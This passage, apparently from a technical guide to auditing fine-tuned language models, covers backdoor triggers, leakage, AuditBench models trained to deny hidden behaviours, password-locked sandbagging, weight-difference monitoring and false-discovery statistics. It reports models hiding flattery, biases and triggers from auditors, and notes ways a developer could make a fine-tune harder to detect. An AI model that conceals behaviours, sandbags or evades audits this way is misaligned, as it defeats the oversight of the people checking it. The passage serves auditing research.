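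Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data, which made the written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier advice, because Minder and colleagues added web text to models with strong traces, while the medical models had almost no readable traces to remove.

Wang and colleagues prefer to scale down the weight changes after fine-tuning. In one medical model, scaling them to 80 per cent of their original size left the planted bias about as common as before. This would probably shrink the confidence shifts too, so a developer could make a fine-tune harder to detect with little effect on the behaviour.

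Researchers can also be too quick to attribute a failed audit to a flawed model organism. When Google DeepMind's agent failed to find that a model assumed its user was female, the company argued that the problem was the model organism. That may be right, but an auditor who misses a behaviour in a real model can't explain the failure that way.

### Behaviour behind a trigger

Random prompts will probably miss a backdoor like the one described earlier, whose trigger appears in one prompt in a million. The chance that n prompts include the trigger at least once is

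1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

For 10,000 prompts this is about 1 per cent. A 95 per cent chance takes about 3 million prompts.

If the two models are identical on every prompt that doesn't trigger the behaviour, computing probabilities on those prompts instead of sampling answers doesn't help, because every confidence shift is zero and there is no difference to amplify.

Confidence shifts can reveal the behaviour on prompts without the trigger only if training also changed probabilities on those prompts, which is called leakage. Some text that shows the behaviour must have a positive log-ratio on such a prompt, and the log-ratio must be larger than noise and general sharpening would produce. In the following example, a single token starts the behaviour.

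| | Reference | Tuned, no leakage | Tuned, slight leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the trigger | 10⁻⁹ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability without the trigger | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Log-ratio without the trigger | | 0 | 4.6 |
| Chance of seeing it in 10,000 answers without the trigger | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Probability without the trigger, amplified at a strength of 3 | | 10⁻⁹ | 9% |

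If a behaviour leaks slightly into responses to ordinary prompts, ordinary sampling would almost certainly miss it, but amplification would find it quickly. The sleeper agent that Goodfire tested leaked in this way.

A fine-tuned behaviour is likely to leak somewhat into responses to ordinary prompts because every behaviour uses the same weights, but a developer can train the model to reduce this leakage. Wang and colleagues gave each medical model 1,500 examples with the patient characteristic meant to trigger the bias and 500 without it, which helped confine the bias to the intended patients. A developer who wanted to hide a behaviour could also penalise any change in probabilities on ordinary prompts.

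Deliberate hiding has already misled auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to underperform unless a password appeared, partly by imitating a weaker model's full output probabilities. The auditors classified one model in five correctly, and two in five once they could train the models themselves.

An auditor is more likely to encounter a trigger if they can guess the setting where it appears. A trigger found in one in a million prompts overall might appear in one in a hundred prompts from people who say they work at a particular company. A sample of about 300 such prompts would have a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once.

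### Models trained not to confess

AuditBench, a collection of 56 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, tests auditors on behaviours that the models deny having. The 14 behaviours include flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests and inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, the researchers built four versions of Llama 3.3 70B by combining two ways of adding the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to disclose it.

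Each model was trained to have a behaviour using either 40,000 documents describing it or 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. An automated questioner then got the model to confess to the behaviour, and another model rewrote those answers to remove the admission. Some models were trained only on the rewritten answers. Others were trained on both versions, with the confessions marked as bad, which made them harder to audit.

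An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. With that tool, an assistant model wrote many openings of raw text for the audited model to continue. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

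An auditor may be able to find triggers by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that read internal activity helped. When the agent had the model write the user's turns, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and 14 of 16 on a conversation-trained one. An auditor with both checkpoints could compare the users that each model invents.

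### Adversarial decoding and rank truncation

The tools in that study examined only the tuned model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* used AuditBench to test two methods that compare the tuned model with the reference model.

Rank truncation works on the difference between the models' weights, ΔW. A technique called singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into simple parts:

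ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern, v, in a layer's input and adds one pattern, u, to the layer's output. Its strength is σ, and the strongest part comes first. The auditor keeps only the first part of each matrix and adds it to the reference model. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has parts of strength 3 and 1. Truncation keeps the part of strength 3, a matrix in which every entry is 1.5.

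In *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, each truncated model answered 15 prompts that invited it to admit to unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded on 85 to 98 per cent of document-trained models, but only 18 to 38 per cent of conversation-trained ones, which is near the baseline.

The proposed explanation, still unverified, is that the strongest part contains the behaviour and the weaker parts contain the secrecy training, so truncation removes the secrecy. If this is right, truncation can at best restore the model's confession rate from before the secrecy training. That rate was 59 per cent for document-trained models and 10.5 per cent for conversation-trained models, which would explain much of the gap.

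AuditBench may also suit this method unusually well, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour and the secrecy as two separate sets of weight changes and then added them together. If a developer trained both at once, they might be harder to separate. The original AuditBench experiments also used a different agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the success rates aren't directly comparable.

Truncation worked poorly on behaviours that depend on context, such as hiding messages only in text meant for training other models, and on the model with 52 hidden beliefs. GPT-5 identified none of those beliefs when truncation kept only the strongest part of each matrix. When it kept two or three parts, GPT-5's ten guesses included three of the beliefs.

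Adversarial decoding, like logit diff amplification, exaggerates the differences between the models' logits, so it needs only their outputs. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the method matched rank truncation. It also worked when a reference model given a safety prompt replaced the original model. The secrecy training had evidently made revealing tokens rare but still recoverable.

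### Looking inside when the outputs are silent

A fine-tune that adds a triggered behaviour must change the weights, even if it leaves every answer to ordinary prompts unchanged. The weights therefore contain evidence of the behaviour, but the auditor still has to interpret it.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the same decomposition to monitor a deployed model. They take the 20 strongest output patterns in the weight difference for each of two matrices per layer. As the model handles ordinary traffic, the monitor records the highest and lowest similarity between the model's activations and each pattern. It flags any prompt that produces a similarity outside the range seen so far, then widens the range to include it.

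False alarms become rarer as more prompts are processed. If ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the nth one has at most a 1/n chance of setting a new high for a given pattern, and at most the same chance of setting a new low. With t patterns, the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 patterns, so the rate falls below 1 per cent after about 256,000 prompts.

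Tests of the monitor used models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93 per cent of answers to triggered prompts, with under 1 per cent false alarms. In the ninth it flagged 67 per cent, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic. Nobody has to guess the trigger, because the monitor checks every prompt as users send it. But an auditor who runs it on a fixed collection of prompts before release still has the one-in-a-million problem, and can't find a trigger that isn't in the collection.

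Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to three widely used open models, which gives some evidence from outside model organisms. They ran a million conversations through each model and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ones that matched each pattern most and least strongly. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen 2.5's patterns, two of Llama 3.1's and one of OLMo's. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them 50 per cent of the time, OLMo 26 per cent and Llama 6 per cent. The method correctly singled out Qwen as the heaviest emoji user, but the number of patterns is only a rough guide to how often a model uses emoji, since OLMo had one fewer pattern than Llama and used far more.

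Sparse-feature comparison tries to explain a fine-tune's changes in terms a person can understand. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Farnadi and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned versions of models on public web text and conversations. Their method trains a crosscoder, a separate network that represents both versions' activations as combinations of a few features from a large shared set. It then measures whether the fine-tune amplified or suppressed each feature, and labels those that changed. Across five models, the method predicted side effects such as lost chemistry knowledge with up to 95 per cent accuracy, without using the fine-tuning data.

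A crosscoder can learn only features that appear in its training text, so it will not learn one for a trigger that never occurs there. Rare features are also hard to detect. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a test of sparse autoencoders, which find such features in a single model. The autoencoders' score for detecting a concept fell from 0.70 when half the examples contained it to 0.24 when 1 per cent did. For more common changes, access to the models' internals may add little. Kempf and colleagues found that a language model that compared only the two models' answers did about as well as a sparse-feature method, and typically described the differences more abstractly.

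An auditor with access to the weights can also test a specific suspicion by training the model further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains between 3 and 25 per cent of a model's parameters on the suspected behaviour, which becomes more prominent in models that already had it than in models that didn't. This difference separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, and the paper also applies the method to hidden behaviours that arose naturally in open models. Training too many parameters removes the difference, presumably because any model can then learn the behaviour from scratch.

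All these internal methods require the tuned model's weights, and most also require the reference model's. Companies that sell access to a closed model don't normally share either set of weights with outsiders. Internal methods can also be much slower. Brzozowski and colleagues timed the Activation Difference Lens at about 48 minutes per small model and Contrastive Decoding Diffing at 17 seconds. Contrastive Decoding Diffing also recovered more of the invented facts.

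## Confirming a flagged change and limiting false alarms

An auditor can use large confidence shifts to decide where to look, but a large shift could come from noise, general sharpening, familiar wording or a new way of phrasing the same answer. An audit of thousands of items will also produce some large shifts by chance. Suppose the noise in each shift has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the fine-tune changed nothing. The largest of 10,000 shifts would still typically be about 1.9, suggesting that an answer had become nearly seven times as likely. When the auditor selects items for their large shifts, those shifts will also tend to overstate any real change.

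### How many flagged changes are real

Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 probes, each a group of prompts with its own p-value, and the fine-tune changed the model's behaviour on 1 per cent of them. The test detects 80 per cent of these changes and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the unchanged probes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Unchanged | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
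| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged probes, or 14 per cent, are real changes. If the fine-tune had changed 10 per cent of the probes, the same test would flag 1,250, and 64 per cent of those would be real. The auditor doesn't know in advance what share of the probes changed, so they can't work out from a p-value below 0.05 alone how likely a flagged change is to be real.

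### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg published a way to limit the share of false alarms among flagged results. The auditor chooses a limit q, such as 5 per cent, and then follows these steps:

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m probes.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the p-value in position i with i × q / m.
4. Find the last position where the p-value is at or below this threshold.
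5. Flag that probe and every probe before it. If no p-value meets its threshold, flag nothing.

Here are the six smallest p-values from ten probes, with q at 5 per cent. The other four are all above 0.12.

| Position | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.120 | 0.030 |

The procedure flags the first four probes. It includes the third, which misses its own threshold, because the fourth meets its threshold. A plain cutoff of 0.05 would flag five. The Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, would flag two.

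The procedure controls the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged probes that are false alarms over many audits. An audit that flags nothing counts as zero. If the p-values of the unchanged probes are independent, the rate is at most q times the share of unchanged probes, as *Multiple testing* (2026) explains.

With this protection, an audit can miss many real changes. If the test scores in the 10,000-probe example have bell-shaped distributions, the procedure flags only about 12 probes, of which 11 are real changes. It removes almost all the false alarms, but also 69 of the 80 real changes that would be flagged without it. With four times as many independent prompts in each probe, it would flag about 103 probes, of which 98 would be real changes. An auditor with a fixed budget may therefore do better with fewer, larger probes.

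### When probes are correlated

Probes in an audit are rarely independent, because they share wording and every score comes from the same two sets of weights. The guarantee still holds for some kinds of positive dependence, such as one-sided tests (which look for a change in only one direction) on bell-shaped scores with no negative correlations. To cover every kind of dependence, the auditor can divide q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. With 10,000 probes the sum is 9.8, so a q of 5 per cent becomes about 0.5 per cent and the test misses more real changes.

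An auditor looking for unexpected changes usually needs two-sided tests. Statisticians had long believed that, for two-sided tests on normally distributed scores, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below the chosen level q, however the scores are correlated. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this with a counterexample, found by GPT-5.6 Pro, in which the rate is above 1.04 per cent when q is 1 per cent. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) proves that the rate can't exceed a limit of order q × log(1/q), so an auditor can still keep it below any target by choosing a small enough q.

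Correlated noise affects individual audits much more than the average. *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not* (Sun, 2026) reports simulations of 10,000 two-sided tests with an expected false-alarm share of 9 per cent. The average share stayed close to 9 per cent at every level of correlation tried, but with a typical correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation between data sets rose from 1.1 to 5.2 percentage points. One audit could easily have 4 per cent false alarms and another 14 per cent. This happens because shared noise can spread out the scores of all the unchanged probes at once, pushing many of them past the threshold.

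The procedure also protects only against false alarms caused by chance. If a fine-tune sharpened every probability, thousands of probes could have tiny p-values for that reason alone, and the procedure would correctly flag them all. The auditor needs control models to distinguish such general effects from specific ones.

### Comparing a model with itself

The simplest control is to run the whole audit on two copies of the reference model. Any difference it reports is a false alarm. This tests every step, including any AI model that reads the answers and describes how they differ.

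The auditor should also measure the noise in the tuned model, which may be greater than in the original model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, put the same 440 unsafe requests to each model five times. The share of requests a model fulfilled varied between runs enough to affect a researcher's conclusions, and generally varied more after fine-tuning.

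Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, ran this kind of null test on a crosscoder designed to find small changes. Each of its shared features has one vector for reconstructing the reference model's activations, d_R, and one for the tuned model's, d_T. Comparing the vectors' lengths shows whether the feature belongs mainly to one model:

R = ‖d_R‖ / (‖d_R‖ + ‖d_T‖)

A feature that both models use equally has an R of 0.5, and one that only the reference model uses has an R near 1. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for the features meant to capture differences, so the two vectors for each feature differed in length by at most about 3 per cent. Amplifying or suppressing any one of these features had no systematic effect on behaviour.

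The null test result suggests that the method doesn't flag its own training noise as a change, but the result can't show that the method correctly explains real differences between models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents an existing feature, and that methods of this kind can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. The null test can't reveal this error because it compares two identical models, so no feature has been rotated.

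Kassem and colleagues also report no "method-level false positives" in ten model organisms, but they use the term for a failure to find any feature that controls the behaviour, which is normally called a miss. Their other tests give a better idea of false alarms. They examined the three highest-ranked features for each organism, and in most cases only the first affected the trained behaviour.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

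Fine-tuning the reference model on harmless data of the same size and format shows which changes almost any such fine-tune would cause. When Kempf and colleagues examined the model with a hidden assumption that its user was female, their methods missed the assumption and reported that the tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers with more factual errors. The description of factual errors applied to 26.5 per cent of fresh pairs of answers, and it matched the correct model in 72 per cent of those. The differences were real, but a control model trained on ordinary conversations might well have shown them too.

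Harmless data can also make a model less safe. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two public collections of everyday instructions, each with 14,624 examples and no safety questions. In every case, the tuned model fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than its reference model. When they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, the increase was much smaller. This suggests that the new content or format of the answers, rather than the mechanics of training, caused most of the damage.

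*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) used two matched controls to test a score based on a model's internal activity. The training data for some fine-tunes included harmful medical advice, while the data for the controls included the same proportion of either a harmless legal persona or random tokens. The score separated the harmful fine-tunes from clean ones almost perfectly, but it separated the controls from clean ones no better than chance. This is evidence that the score responds to harmful content rather than to any unusual data, although the comparison used only one model with half a billion weights.

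### Repeating the training run

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because a random seed determines details such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues trained five models for each combination of starting model and data. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73 per cent of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another. An auditor who compared one customer-service model with one control could easily mistake a gap this large for an effect of the training data.

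Several control runs show how much variation to expect. If the audited fine-tune were no different from n harmless controls, it would have a 1/(n + 1) chance of showing the largest shift. With five controls, that chance is 17 per cent. An auditor who relied on ranking alone would need 19 controls to reduce it to 5 per cent.

A change that appears in only one of five runs on the developer's data is still real in that checkpoint, and it matters if the developer releases that checkpoint. But the data alone don't explain the change. An outside auditor usually can't repeat the developer's run, but they can train controls on public data if they have the reference model's weights.

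### Describing a difference and testing the description

Pope and colleagues automated the step from a difference between two models to a tested description of it. Their pipeline compares written answers of up to 112 tokens, since two models can begin in the same way and then diverge:

1. Sort prompts into groups by topic and have both models answer them.
2. Divide each group's prompts into two sets, one for proposing a difference and one for testing it. All the answers to a prompt stay in the same set.
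3. Show GPT-5 about 20 answers from each model and ask it to describe how their content differs.
4. Give a second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the description and one answer from the test set. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the reference model.
5. Test whether the reference model's answers score higher than the tuned model's, then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5 per cent to all the descriptions from that prompt collection.
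6. Have GPT-5 summarise the themes in the descriptions that pass.

The team tried this on three changes to Llama models. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed over three runs.

| Change to the model | Personality and values (135 groups) | Sentence completion (50 groups) | Common misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
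| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning analysed questions step by step, more often described itself as an AI, and rejected harm more consistently. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up this caution from DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had used human feedback. But the reference model was a raw text predictor, so training it on almost any assistant's answers might have had a similar effect. A control fine-tune would help tell the two explanations apart.

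The edited model's drift into Albanian and Belarusian politics probably came from the edits, one of which made Tirana the answer to a question. The model also often responded to statements about personality with diagnostic labels and rating scales, possibly because the edits used structured questions.

To check whether the pipeline could find a known difference, the team instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt one of 36 traits, such as an interest in music, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. On prompts about the other 35 traits, an average of 34.6 descriptions passed. Every run produced at least one description that named the trait, but only about 65 per cent of the prompt groups produced one. The second model could still tell the answers apart well using descriptions that didn't name the trait, with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that did. A description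 can therefore pass the test without identifying the main change.

The evidence on false alarms is encouraging but limited. No description passed on the personality prompts in any of the three unlearning runs, which Pope and colleagues take as a sign that the pipeline doesn't report differences that aren't there. But a pipeline that produced a false finding in half of these comparisons would still have a one-in-eight chance of producing none in three runs. A lone difference also needed an AUC of about 0.60 to pass, so the pipeline could have missed smaller ones. Comparing two identical models many times would measure the false-alarm rate more directly.

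The misconception results may be less reliable than their p-values indicate, because the test treats all judgements as independent. The misconception groups average 54 questions, so the 120 to 400 judgements for each description had to include repeated answers to the same questions.

The results also depend on the second model. When Pope and colleagues replaced Qwen with Gemini or GPT-5-nano, the number of descriptions that passed for the unlearned model fell from about ten to one or two across all three collections. A weaker judge could miss real differences, so the drop doesn't refute the original findings, but an auditor should be cautious about treating a low count as evidence of a small change. At about 9 cents per description, repeating the test with several judges is affordable.

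### A worked audit

In this invented example, a retailer fine-tunes a chat assistant on 15,000 customer-service conversations. To score refusals on 200 groups of 50 prompts, the auditor adds up the probabilities of several refusal openings under both models and corrects for general sharpening. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags 12 groups in which refusals became less likely.

The auditor also trains five control models, each with a different seed, on 15,000 harmless conversations of similar length and format. Their confidence falls similarly in eight of the 12 groups. The other four groups all concern prescription medicines, and the largest falls are on questions about how much to take.

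The tuned model may now be giving doses, or sending customers to a pharmacist in words that aren't on the auditor's list of refusals. To find out, the auditor writes down a hypothesis: "When a customer asks how much of a prescription medicine to take, the tuned model gives a specific dose more often than the reference model does." Before collecting more data, the auditor also decides how many prompts to use and how to classify the answers, and judges that a rise of 3 percentage points would matter.

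Someone who hasn't seen the flagged prompts writes 400 new ones about a range of medicines. Reusing the flagged prompts would probably exaggerate the change, because the auditor selected them for their large shifts.

Each model answers every prompt five times in the normal chat format, at the settings customers would get. One answer per prompt would be a poor measure because a model can make different decisions on the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that repeated answers flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8 per cent at temperature 0 and 19.4 per cent at temperature 1. The auditor shuffles the 4,000 answers, and a judge classifies them without being told which model wrote each one. A person checks a sample of the classifications.

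| Answer | Reference | Tuned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 82% | 64% | −18 |
| Refers the customer to a pharmacist or doctor, with no dose | 10% | 17% | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose | 8% | 19% | +11 |

To calculate an interval, the auditor finds the difference between the two models' rates of giving a dose on each prompt. These 400 differences have a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the 95 per cent interval is

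0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.30 / √400 = 0.11 ± 0.03

The rise is about 8 to 14 percentage points. Treating all 4,000 answers as independent would give a margin of error of only 2 percentage points, which is too narrow because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

On the same prompts, the five control models give a dose at rates 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 points above the reference model's. If such changes follow a bell-shaped distribution, we would expect a sixth harmless fine-tune to change the rate by somewhere between a 1-point decrease and a 6-point increase. The customer-service model's 11-point rise is well above this range, so the general effects of fine-tuning probably don't explain it.

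The auditor can now report that the tuned model gives a specific dose in 19 per cent of answers to questions like these, compared with 8 per cent before the fine-tune. Refusals fell by 18 percentage points, but 7 of those points came from answers that referred the customer to a professional, so the fall alone would have overstated the problem. A pharmacist still has to check whether the doses are dangerous.

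If the interval had included zero, the auditor would have reported the change as unconfirmed. Testing one hypothesis after another on the same 400 prompts would eventually produce a false finding by chance, so each new hypothesis would need fresh prompts.
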